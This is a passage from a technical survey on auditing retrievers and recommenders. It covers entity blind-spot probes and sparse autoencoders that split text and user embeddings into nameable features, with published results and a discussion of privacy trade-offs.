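They sampled entities from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and represented each one by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article. The entities directly linked to it served as queries. For example, "Romanesque architecture" might be a query that should find a particular church. For each query, the retriever ranked the target among 799 entities with no direct link to the query. The retrieval probability score (RPS) of an entity x is

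RPSₖ(x) = (number of queries that rank x in the top k) / (number of queries for x)

With k = 50, an RPS of 0.2 means the entity reached the top 50 for one in five of its queries. Contriever averaged only about 0.11, compared with about 0.06 for random ranking.

A low RPS score doesn't always mean the retriever has failed, because RPS measures how well embeddings reflect Wikidata's links, and those links are only a rough guide to what users would find relevant. For example, Wikidata might link a footballer to their country of citizenship, but someone searching for that country probably doesn't want the footballer.

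Taghavi and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of eight retrievers to predict RPS from an entity's embedding. On held-out entities, their predictions correlated with measured RPS at 0.64 to 0.78. When the team sorted entities into low, middle and high bands, the probes predicted the right band 66% to 80% of the time.

Contriever's probe was right for 80% of entities, but its balanced accuracy was only 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. ReasonIR-8B's probe had the highest balanced accuracy, at 66%.

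The proposed remedy adds background information to documents that mention entities with a predicted RPS below 0.3. Software finds the names in each document, and keyword search fetches two Wikipedia introductions for each name below that threshold. The system then indexes extra copies of the document, each with one introduction attached. Alternatively, a language model inserts short explanations into the text of a single extra copy.

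Attaching introductions raised the average of NDCG@5 and NDCG@10 by 0.034, 0.068 and 0.017 on three benchmarks. The language-model version raised it by 0.024, 0.022 and 0.018. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. On three subjects from the BRIGHT benchmark, random Wikipedia text raised the BGE-M3 encoder's NDCG@10 from 0.104 to 0.109, while the targeted introductions raised it to 0.139.

It is less certain that the probe itself helps much. For BGE-M3, it flagged 95% of the named entities in BRIGHT, so the targeted method explained almost every name. The paper gives two different scores for explaining every name, 0.126 and 0.133. If the second is correct, the probe accounts for very little of the improvement.

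### Checks before launch and their cost

An operator can run the paired tests on a sample, so the computation needn't grow with the corpus. Moving the answer to ten places in each of 1,000 documents takes 10,000 document embeddings. The results can help the operator choose an encoder and decide how finely to split documents. Based on the *PosIR* figures, keeping chunks under about 512 tokens should avoid much, but not all, of the position bias.

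The blind-spot probe can give an operator a list of names to test before users search for them. The operator can write realistic queries about those names and check whether the retriever returns the right documents. This check matters because the probe was trained on Wikipedia introductions and may be less accurate on contracts or medical notes. If the list includes nearly every name, that suggests a weakness in the encoder more than in particular documents.

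To train the probe, the operator has to measure RPS for many entities, and repeat this after changing encoders. The check then requires finding every name in the corpus and embedding each mention. An encoder that exposes its token vectors can supply these embeddings while it embeds the document. If the encoder returns only one vector per text, every name in a document gets the same score, so the check can flag documents but can't distinguish the names within them.

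The remedy takes more resources than the check. In BRIGHT, the probe for BGE-M3 flagged an average of 0.96 entities per document, and each flagged entity adds two copies. At that rate, a corpus of 10 million documents would need about 19 million extra vectors. BGE-M3's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so at four bytes per number, storage would rise from about 41 to 120 gigabytes before compression. The language-model version adds at most one vector per document, but could require generating up to 10 million texts.

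Operators can make the additions only for the names with the lowest predicted scores, but they lose much of the benefit. With the extra copies capped at 40% of the corpus size, BGE-M3's NDCG@10 on the three BRIGHT subjects rose from 0.104 to 0.116, about a third of the full gain. Wikipedia also doesn't cover most private customers or internal projects, so a company would have to supply its own descriptions of them.

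## Splitting text embeddings into nameable features

Probes and paired tests check only for what an auditor already suspects. Researchers have therefore tried to split embeddings into parts that a person can name, so that an auditor can read a list of what the vectors encode. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

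### Superposition

A vector of 1,024 numbers allows only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but texts differ in far more ways than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store the extra concepts along directions that partly overlap. This works because any one text involves only a few of the concepts, so the overlaps rarely cause confusion.

Three concepts can share two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

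w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about concept 1 alone has the embedding (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the largest one identifies the concept. A text about concepts 1 and 2 has the embedding (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two largest still identify the right concepts, but each is half what it would be if its concept appeared alone.

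Neither coordinate here has a meaning by itself. The first is positive for concept 1 and negative for the other two. For the same reason, an auditor can't expect to find a single "dialect coordinate" in a real embedding.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has to find the overlapping directions without knowing what they are. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, use a standard version with three steps:

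u = W_enc(x − b) + c

z = TopK(u)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the embedding, and u holds one score for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. The result, z, is the sparse code, and its non-zero entries are the text's activations. The last step multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation and adds the results. The vector b starts as a typical embedding from the training data, so the features describe how a text differs from a typical one. The vector c raises or lowers each feature's score.

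For one encoder, BGE-large, x has 1,024 numbers and the dictionary has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active for any text.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², and needs no labelled texts. Because the network can use only 64 directions per text, the error is lowest when its dictionary matches patterns that recur across many texts. Researchers hope that those patterns are concepts a person would recognise.

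Earlier SAEs penalised large activations instead of fixing k. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the penalty because it can push activations below their true values. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, apply the limit k to a whole batch of texts rather than to each text, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

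Some features never activate, which wastes space in the dictionary. For Google's Gemini encoder, Bouchacourt and Brison found that 2,713 of 9,216 features were dead in this sense at k = 64. O'Neill and colleagues use an extra loss that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the active ones missed:

L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

where ê is the reconstruction from the strongest dead features. When Bouchacourt and Brison added this loss, the number of dead features fell to 38.

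The size of the dictionary also affects what an auditor will find. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 features on the same embeddings and found that a broad feature in a small dictionary often split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Within a single dictionary, they found families made up of one general feature and several specific ones that tend to activate alongside it. A trait such as dialect might therefore appear as one feature or as twenty, depending on the dictionary size the auditor chose.

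### Preserving the ranking

A reconstruction can be close to the original embedding and still rank documents differently. If two documents have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can swap them, while a larger error elsewhere may change nothing. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore added a second loss. It turns the scores of a query's relevant documents into shares,

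P(q, d) = e^(s(q, d)) / Σ e^(s(q, d′))

with the sum running over those documents, and penalises any difference between the shares before and after reconstruction:

L_rank = Σ P(q, d) log( P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂) )

To measure the benefit, they searched MS MARCO using only the sparse codes. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.331 with the ranking loss and 0.276 without it, compared with 0.361 for the original embeddings.

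Bouchacourt and Brison instead train with relevance labels. Their second loss pulls a query's sparse code towards the codes of documents people marked as relevant and away from the codes of others, much as developers train an encoder.

The choice of loss matters for an audit. Kang and colleagues penalise departures from the encoder's scores, so a bias in those scores is likely to survive in the codes. Bouchacourt and Brison reward correct answers, which can correct some of the encoder's mistakes. That improves search, but an auditor may be trying to explain those mistakes.

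### Naming features and testing the names

A trained SAE identifies features only by number. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five scientific abstracts that most strongly activated a feature, along with some that didn't activate it, and asked for a label. They then gave a second, smaller model only the label and six other abstracts, three of which activated the feature. The model rated its confidence that each abstract would activate the feature, from −1 to 1. The label's score is the correlation between these ratings and whether the feature actually activated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is perfect.

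Across three SAE sizes, the median correlation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy papers and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine-learning papers. Scores tended to be lower for larger dictionaries with more active features, probably because narrower features are harder to describe. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports that features from text embeddings score higher than features from language models' internal activations.

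This test is fairly easy to pass. The abstracts that didn't activate the feature were chosen at random, so most of them were probably about something else, and an only roughly correct label could still separate the two groups. An auditor who finds a feature named "informal health questions" would want to test the name on formal health questions and on informal questions about other subjects.

Park and colleagues first checked whether features have a consistent meaning. They gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 86% of the time with 32 active features per text and 76% with 128, compared with 10% for guessing.

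They then tested the names by giving annotators a list of a passage's named features and their strengths and asking them to pick the passage out of ten. Annotators chose correctly 94% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic may have been enough to find the right one.

In a harder test, annotators saw a query, two passages and the named features of each, and predicted which passage the retriever ranked higher. In one version, the retriever had returned an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and missed the relevant one, so anyone who chose the better answer would have been wrong. Annotators were right 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the names help people predict a retriever's mistakes, but the main results don't include annotators who worked without the names.

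Kang and colleagues named features with a method called Neuron-to-Graph, which finds the words that trigger a feature and strips away the surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini then summarised those words. The researchers illustrate the names with examples but don't score them. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, one of the five strongest features was "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which seems to mix two meanings of "court".

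### How the four studies compare

| Study | Encoder | Training texts | Retrieval quality kept | Test of names or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 425,000 scientific abstracts | Not tested on a standard benchmark | Median correlation 0.65–0.98 |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE-base | 8.8 million web passages | 96% of MRR at k = 128 | Examples only |
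| Park and colleagues | SimLM | 8.8 million web passages, 0.5 million queries | 80% of MRR at k = 32, 90% at k = 128 | People right 90–94% of the time |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | BGE-large, MedEmbed, Gemini | 244,600 medical texts and 1,400 queries | 108–110% of NDCG@10 on the same corpus at k = 64, 63–90% on others | Mean correlation 0.44–0.49 on the same corpus, 0.21–0.39 on others |

Kang and Park's retrieval figures are for reconstructed embeddings and Bouchacourt and Brison's are for sparse codes, so they aren't comparable. The correlations aren't comparable either, because the tests used different texts and language models.

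In most studies that tried several values of k, allowing more active features per text preserved more of the ranking but made the features harder to interpret. An auditor could train two SAEs, one with a low k to look for suspicious features and one with a higher k to check whether they affect the ranking.

Of the four papers, only Bouchacourt and Brison's focuses on whether feature names still work on a corpus the SAE never saw. Their three encoders are BGE-large, MedEmbed (a version of BGE-large adapted to clinical text), and Gemini, a proprietary encoder that gives customers only the final vectors. An SAE of this kind needs only those vectors, so an outside auditor could build one for a commercial embedding service.

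They trained on CURE, a collection of clinical questions and medical literature, and tested on five other datasets. Two of these, MIRIAD and NFCorpus, also draw mainly on medical literature. The other three match questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with web pages and Wikipedia text. The table gives NDCG@10 for the original embeddings and for sparse codes with 64 or 256 active features.

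| Encoder | CURE | NFCorpus | MIRIAD | Bioinformatics | Biology | Medical Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original | 0.528 | 0.422 | 0.849 | 0.514 | 0.329 | 0.525 |
| Gemini, k = 64 | 0.581 | 0.330 | 0.763 | 0.398 | 0.206 | 0.396 |
| Gemini, k = 256 | 0.599 | 0.374 | 0.805 | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| BGE-large, original | 0.531 | 0.382 | 0.772 | 0.270 | 0.127 | 0.278 |
| BGE-large, k = 64 | 0.571 | 0.319 | 0.688 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.227 |
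| BGE-large, k = 256 | 0.605 | 0.356 | 0.739 | 0.281 | 0.101 | 0.291 |
| MedEmbed, original | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.767 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.259 |
| MedEmbed, k = 64 | 0.564 | 0.318 | 0.693 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.225 |
| MedEmbed, k = 256 | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.744 | 0.281 | 0.089 | 0.249 |

With 128 active features, the score fell between the other two in all but one case.

The improvement on CURE comes from the relevance labels. Without them, the sparse codes scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower and did no better than the original embeddings. On other datasets, the codes usually did worse than the originals, and Gemini's codes scored more than a third lower on Biology at k = 64. An auditor should therefore train the SAE on the operator's own corpus where possible.

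To test the names, Bouchacourt and Brison wrote them using CURE texts alone and reused them unchanged on the other datasets. A small medical language model estimated the chance that each feature was active in a new text. For BGE-large at k = 64, the correlation between these estimates and whether the features were actually active averaged 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other datasets. The corresponding AUCs were 0.74 and 0.62 to 0.68.

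Names therefore carry over only partly to new corpora, but they still describe features much better than they describe raw coordinates. When the team named the coordinates of the original embeddings the same way, the correlation was 0.21 on CURE and 0.05 to 0.20 elsewhere. Lists of characteristic words worked almost as well as the language model's descriptions, so an auditor could produce usable names very cheaply.

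Five medical experts did much better, with their combined answers correct on 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of more than 2,000, so this result applies only to the best names.

The names also fit strong activations better than weak ones. On CURE, the language model's average estimate was 0.46 when a feature was among a text's five strongest, 0.13 when it ranked between 46th and 64th, and 0.06 when it was inactive. This could be a problem for audits, because a writer's dialect or gender is probably a minor part of what a query's embedding encodes.

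### Explaining one ranking

Named features can break a similarity score into parts. Bouchacourt and Brison give an example that uses BGE-large with 64 active features and the CURE query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" Passage A, which ranked first, reports that kidney stones lower quality of life and that repeated episodes lower it further. Passage B, which ranked sixth, describes a questionnaire for patients with a different disease, only a few of whom had been treated for kidney stones. People had marked A as highly relevant and B as not relevant.

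The search ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their sparse codes and the query's. The published activations are already scaled to give each code a length of 1, so a feature's contribution to the cosine is its activation in the query multiplied by its activation in the passage. The table shows these products for the four features that the paper lists.

| Feature | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | A minus B |
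|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 | +0.114 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 | +0.073 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 | −0.049 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 | +0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.594 | 0.424 | +0.170 |

These four features account for 77% of A's cosine similarity and 76% of B's, so the full scores are about 0.77 and 0.56. "Quality of life" contributes most to the gap, followed by "kidney stones". "Kidney disease" adds more to B's score than to A's, but not enough to change the order.

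"Pandemic impact" looks out of place, since neither the query nor passage A mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond to questions about how something affects people's lives, and its name may reflect the pandemic studies in the training corpus. Similarly, for a query about preventing aortic aneurysms, the search ranked an article on preventing Alzheimer's disease second. Of the four listed features, only "venous thromboembolism prevention" was active in that article, and it evidently responds to prevention more generally. An auditor should read the texts that activate a feature before relying on its name.

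The same method can help explain a failure. For another query, about the laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, the passage with the answer ranked 23rd, while one about acne patients ranked fourth. The acne passage scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance". The correct passage scored higher only on "infant health", which wasn't active in the acne passage.

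The acne passage leads by about 0.11 on the four listed features. But those features make up only 53% of its score and 35% of the other passage's. The full scores implied by these percentages differ by only about 0.08, so the remaining features must cancel part of the lead. Listing only the features with the largest differences can therefore exaggerate the gap, so an auditor should also report the total for the features left out.

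These breakdowns explain the ranking produced by the SAE's codes, which isn't quite the encoder's own. If an auditor ranks by reconstructed embeddings instead, the contributions no longer separate neatly. Leaving out the terms that involve b, the dot product of two reconstructions is

x̂_q · x̂_d = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(q) zⱼ(d) (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where zᵢ(q) is the query's activation for feature i, and wᵢ is that feature's direction. Because the directions overlap, "kidney stones" in the query can add to the score through "kidney disease" in the passage. An auditor can still compute these terms, but each one then involves a pair of features, which makes the explanation longer.

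Some retrievers avoid the mismatch by using features to rank documents. Park and colleagues built a search engine that treats features the way keyword search treats words. Its MRR on MS MARCO was 0.368, compared with 0.411 for the original encoder and 0.183 for the keyword formula BM25. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) built a retriever around a ready-made SAE for a language model, and its results were competitive with leading dense retrievers. An operator who used such a system could explain a ranking with the same features that produced it.

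### Changing features to see what happens

A breakdown shows how a score adds up. To test what a feature does, researchers change its activation and run the search again. Raising the activation of feature j by δ adds δwⱼ to the reconstruction.

O'Neill and colleagues took 50 real literature-search queries in each of their two fields and, for each query, switched off one active feature and switched on an unrelated one. A language model then compared the search results from before and after the change and chose which features had changed from five options. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to make the same change. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query, changing features directly gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewording. The test used only features with very reliable names, so the rest of the dictionary may be harder to control.

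The main steering test by Kang and colleagues is less informative. In one version, they found the strongest feature in a query and amplified it in the documents already marked as relevant to that query. At the highest setting, MRR reached a perfect 1.0. In the other, they found the strongest feature in the relevant documents and amplified it in the query. This also improved the results until the change became too large.

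Bouchacourt and Brison call this design "closed-loop" because it uses the same relevant documents to choose which features to amplify and to measure how well the amplification worked. It shows that the codes contain information about relevance, but not that someone who doesn't already know which documents are relevant could find the right feature. A fairer test would choose a feature by its name and measure the effect on documents that weren't used to choose it.

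Kang and colleagues give an example closer to that. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", amplifying a feature about jobs and salaries raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Amplifying a feature about learning and growth raised learning-related documents from three to five. They caution that the link between features and results is a correlation, and that changing a feature may not always have the intended effect.

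### Finding what nobody thought to test

If an auditor already suspects a trait and has labels for it, a probe is usually better. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods on concepts known in advance, but argues that they are well suited to finding unknown ones. It also suggests that auditors could use SAEs to discover concepts that bias a model's outputs.

For a retriever, the auditor could collect queries from two groups of users, encode them with the SAE and list the features that are active more often in one group. The groups themselves still have to come from somewhere, but the auditor doesn't have to guess how their queries differ. With paired queries q and q′, the auditor can also see which features change the score of a document d:

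s(q, d) − s(q′, d) = Σⱼ (zⱼ(q) − zⱼ(q′)) zⱼ(d)

This holds if s is the cosine similarity of sparse codes scaled to length 1. Averaging each term over many pairs and documents gives a ranked list of features to investigate. If most of a dialect gap came from a feature named "informal writing", the auditor could rewrite some queries more formally and check whether the gap shrinks on the original retriever.

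Testing many features will produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 3,072 features at the usual 5% significance level, about 150 will appear to differ between two identical groups. One remedy is to look for differences in half the queries and confirm them in the other half.

None of the four studies tested whether an SAE separates traits such as gender, dialect or politics from the topic of a text. Some evidence suggests that SAEs can learn features for more than topics. O'Neill and colleagues found features for humorous writing and for criticism of scientific theories, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* reports syntactic and pragmatic features as well as semantic ones. The training texts also matter. *Xetrieval* (2026) adds embeddings of texts written by a language model to its training data, so that the SAE trains on more varied ways of expressing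 ideas. An auditor looking for traces of dialect would similarly need plenty of training texts in different dialects.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of the retriever's embeddings. They run each text through the model and apply a ready-made SAE to its internal activations at every token. Keeping each feature's highest activation gives a vector with 65,536 entries, most of which already have names.

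One way to look for unexpected patterns is to search for pairs of features that often occur together but have unrelated names. In one test, researchers hid 10 texts among 990 others. Some of the hidden texts were in Croatian with many emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

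They also examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Without specifying a phrase to look for, they found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes in answers to coding questions too.

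An auditor who can see only search results could use this route to compare the features of documents returned to two groups. The comparison would describe the documents but wouldn't reveal what the stored embeddings encode about users.

An audit also depends on which features the SAE's provider, Goodfire, makes available. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features have no published description, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many features it considered harmful. The removed features could include some that an auditor of bias would most want to see.

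## Splitting user embeddings into nameable behaviours

A user embedding is built from a history of purchases, films or songs rather than from text. An SAE can still split the vector into features, and researchers can name each feature by looking at the histories of the people who activate it most. Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon give a reason to expect this to work. They treat each person as a mixture of a few common behaviours, such as owning a dog or caring for a new baby, and show that averaging purchases into one vector adds those behaviours together.

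### Why averaging adds up behaviours

Suppose shoppers share a set of K behaviours, and p_k(z) is the chance that behaviour k leads to purchase z. Any one user follows only a few of the behaviours, in proportions w_k that sum to 1. The chance that this user's next purchase is z is then

p(z) = Σ_k w_k p_k(z)

The recommender converts each purchase to a vector f(z) and averages the vectors over the user's T purchases:

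u = (1/T) Σ_t f(z_t)

With enough purchases, this average comes close to the expected value of f(z). Substituting the mixture for p(z) splits that value into one term per behaviour:

u ≈ Σ_z p(z) f(z) = Σ_k w_k [ Σ_z p_k(z) f(z) ] = Σ_k w_k d_k

Here d_k is the average vector of purchases that come from behaviour k alone. The embedding is therefore a sum of behaviour directions weighted by the user's proportions.

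As a small example, let owning a dog have the direction (1, 0) and being a new parent the direction (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap because the two groups buy some of the same things. A user who is 70% dog owner and 30% new parent has the embedding

u = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24)

An auditor who took the dot product of u with the new-parent direction would get 0.72, more than twice the true weight of 0.3. The other 0.42 comes from the dog purchases, whose direction partly overlaps with the new-parent direction. Someone with a dog and no baby would score 0.6. The auditor has to separate the overlapping directions to read the embedding correctly.

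The sum is only approximate for a short history. With 55 purchases, chance would typically shift the share of baby-related ones by about 6 percentage points either way. The shopping embeddings from Kozaczuk's team also differ from a plain average because the team damped large counts before compressing them.

Sequence models depart from it further, since each item's vector depends on the items before it. The team argues that averaging a transformer's hidden states should still give roughly a sum of behaviours, perhaps more finely divided ones. The argument doesn't cover recommenders that take the vector from a single position, such as the last item.

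### Why simpler methods struggle

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which users vary most, but they must all be at right angles to each other. The two directions in the example are about 53 degrees apart. If PCA placed its first axis along (1, 0), its second would have to be (0, 1), which matches neither behaviour. A pure new parent would then be described as 0.6 of the first axis plus 0.8 of the second. Rotating both axes together doesn't help, because they stay 90 degrees apart.

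PCA also can't return more directions than the embedding has numbers. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose strengths vary independently, has the same limit but doesn't require the directions to be at right angles. K-means groups similar users and uses the centre of each group as a direction. It can return any number of directions, but a group's centre may blend several behaviours. In principle, an SAE avoids the limit on the number of directions, the need for right angles and the blending of behaviours.

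### A test with known behaviours

Nobody knows the true behaviours of real shoppers, so Kozaczuk's team created 100,000 synthetic shoppers with known behaviours. A language model defined 75 behaviours, including "Marathon Runner", "Home Bartender" and "New Parent", and the team gave each shopper two to six of them in random proportions. Another language model then wrote matching purchase histories, with a median length of about 55 orders, and made 5% to 20% of each history unrelated noise.

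The team trained a transformer recommender on these histories, averaged its final hidden states into embeddings of 256 numbers, and then fitted an SAE with 300 features. A behaviour counted as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the behaviour's true direction. The SAE recovered 73 of the 75 behaviours.

| Method | Behaviours recovered | Match with users' true proportions | Median correlation of a single feature |
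|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 97% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SAE, similar features merged | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 59% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Topic model on raw purchases | Not applicable | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The third column is the average cosine similarity between a user's true proportions and those the method recovered. Even a linear fit to the true proportions reached only 0.78. The last column shows how well a single feature tracks the behaviour it matches best.

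The SAE is much better at finding behaviours than at measuring how much of each a person has. A single SAE feature is also a poor measure of a behaviour, because the SAE often splits one behaviour across several features. Merging features with similar directions nearly doubles the correlation, but ICA still does better. An auditor who reads features one at a time might therefore prefer ICA, even though it misses some behaviours.

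The SAE may have recovered more behaviours partly because it had a larger dictionary, with 300 directions against 75 for ICA, K-means and PCA. In a separate test, the team averaged the vectors of the product names and compressed the results to between 16 and 128 numbers. With 512 directions in this test, K-means recovered more behaviours than the SAE from vectors of up to 48 numbers, though it matched users' proportions less well.

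Near-random dictionaries have matched trained SAEs on some language models, so the team also tried an SAE whose directions stay close to random ones. It performed about as well as the ordinary SAE only when the vectors were short. The paper plots this result without exact figures, and the team tested it only on the averaged product vectors, not on the transformer's embeddings or on real data.

The larger limitation is that these shoppers were built as mixtures of behaviours. The test shows that an SAE can recover such mixtures from embeddings, but not that real people's embeddings have this structure.

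### Searching for people in plain language

On real data, Kozaczuk's team tested whether named features could find groups of people from a written description. The purchase data came with a survey in which the shoppers had reported life events. The search worked as follows:

1. For each of the SAE's 512 features, a language model saw the purchase categories of ten users who activated it strongly and ten who didn't. It described what set the first ten apart, with names such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", and rated its own confidence. The team discarded names rated below 0.6.
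2. Given a query such as a request for new parents, a second model rated each feature's relevance from 0 to 10. The search kept up to 50 features with a rating of at least 5.
3. The search scored each user with a weighted sum of their activations on those features, Σ_j a_j z_j, where a_j depends on how well feature j's name and description fit the query.

The searcher needs no examples of known new parents. Nor does the embedding model need any training on text.

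The main measure is lift. If n users belong to the group, lift is the share of group members among the n highest-scoring users, divided by the group's share of all users. The table also shows AUC. The text baseline skips the SAE and compares the query with the average embedding of each user's purchase category names.

| Method | Life events, lift | Life events, AUC | Product categories, lift | Product categories, AUC |
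|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 5.30 | 0.715 | 1.93 | 0.705 |
| ICA | 4.75 | 0.713 | 1.86 | 0.695 |
| K-means | 4.29 | 0.676 | 1.85 | 0.680 |
| Text baseline | 2.13 | 0.636 | 1.39 | 0.633 |

The life-event lift of 5.30 is the average for two events in 2021, becoming a parent and moving home. Since 21.5% of respondents had moved, the lift for movers can't exceed about 4.7, so the lift for new parents must be at least 5.9. New parents made up 5.2% of respondents, or 226 people. If the search for movers was no worse than guessing, then between about 30% and 50% of the 226 people ranked highest for "new parent" were new parents.

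Other life events would probably be harder to find. The team left out events such as divorce and changing jobs because too few people reported them or because they didn't show up in the categories people bought. The 5.30 figure therefore applies to events that clearly affect what people buy.

In the product-category searches, the team tested prediction by ranking people using purchases made before 2021 and checking who later bought items such as pet supplies or baby products. The lifts for these searches are lower partly because the groups are larger. More than half of the shoppers counted as pet owners, so no method could have reached a lift of 2 for that group.

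### Where simpler methods did as well

ICA and the SAE tied on AUC for life events. The SAE had higher lift for these events, but the size of its lead depended on which language model wrote the names. In one run that used the open model Llama 3.3 70B instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lead shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03.

On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, the team ran 32 searches, such as "Fans of Quentin Tarantino films", and counted a user as a fan if they had rated at least three titles on a list. K-means and the SAE performed about equally. With SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next film, lift was 2.53 for the SAE and 2.16 for K-means, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With BERT4Rec, which predicts withheld films, K-means was slightly ahead, 2.41 to 2.38. The text baseline had the lowest lift, 1.64, but a marginally higher AUC than either method.

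The SAE did have other advantages on this dataset. It gave a score above zero to about 98% of the people each search was meant to find, compared with 81% to 85% for K-means. Its descriptions of an audience were also less repetitive. The top five K-means features for describing *Jurassic Park* viewers were all variations on comedy. An auditor would learn more from the SAE's top five, which included thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

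Some features tracked how many films a person had watched rather than which ones. Heavy watchers have seen more of everything, so such a feature can improve almost any search without revealing anything about taste. The team therefore compared the users who activated each feature most strongly with users who had watched a similar number of films but didn't activate it. If the two groups didn't differ in the genres or eras they watched, the team relabelled the feature as a measure of engagement. An auditor who finds a feature that differs between men and women should run the same check, because one group may use the service more.

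### Searching for age, gender and occupation

The film search results could have come from matching titles, because the language model named features based on film titles and the team also used titles to decide who counted as a fan. To check this, the team searched for 14 age, gender and occupation groups, defined by labels that users had reported themselves. No part of the method had access to these labels.

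| Method | Average AUC | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on BERT4Rec embeddings | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| SAE on SASRec embeddings | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| Text baseline | 0.54 | 1.28 |

K-means also beat the text baseline, so the result doesn't depend on using an SAE. The paper gives only averages over the 14 groups, which could hide large differences between groups such as gender and a rare occupation.

These searches are weak compared with trained probes, which inferred gender from MovieLens-1M embeddings with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.76, though the comparison is rough because the embeddings and traits differ. However, each trait needs a separate probe and labelled users, whereas the named features were prepared once and then let anyone search for any group they could describe.

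### Easier to find, easier to misuse

Kozaczuk and colleagues recognise that naming features can both protect privacy and threaten it. An operator with a list of named features can look for sensitive ones and exclude them before another team uses the embeddings. But the same list makes private facts easier to infer for anyone who holds the embeddings and the histories of the users who served as examples for naming.

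Naming 512 features with 20 examples each takes at most 10,240 of those histories, or only about one in 10,000 users on a platform with 100 million. Someone who also obtained the trained SAE and the list of feature names wouldn't need any histories.

Feature names can also suggest traits that the underlying behaviour doesn't establish. For the shopping data, the team asked the language model to infer what kind of people the ten strong activators were, including their stage of life and household. One of the K-means features for *Jurassic Park* viewers was named "LGBT romantic comedy and drama". The name describes films, but someone with access to the vectors could use the feature to list users and guess their sexual orientation.

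The evidence that these features can be misused is stronger than the evidence that they can protect users. Kozaczuk's team measured how well people can search with the features but didn't test whether excluding a feature hides the trait. The trait might still be detectable, because one behaviour often spread over several features in the synthetic test. The paper's claim that operators can't find and exclude sensitive directions in an ordinary dense embedding is too strong, because an operator with labelled users can find such a direction with a linear probe.

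### SAEs inside recommenders

Other researchers have used SAEs mainly to understand and adjust recommendations. They decompose different vectors and score the features differently, so a good result in one study doesn't necessarily help an auditor answer a question about users.

In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) decomposed both user and item embeddings. Their SAE has to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as the vectors, so they added the loss

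L_pred = average of (ŷ − ỹ)²

where ŷ is the recommender's original score for a user and an item, and ỹ is its score after the SAE has reconstructed both embeddings. Without this term, the reconstructed embeddings gave noticeably different recommendations.

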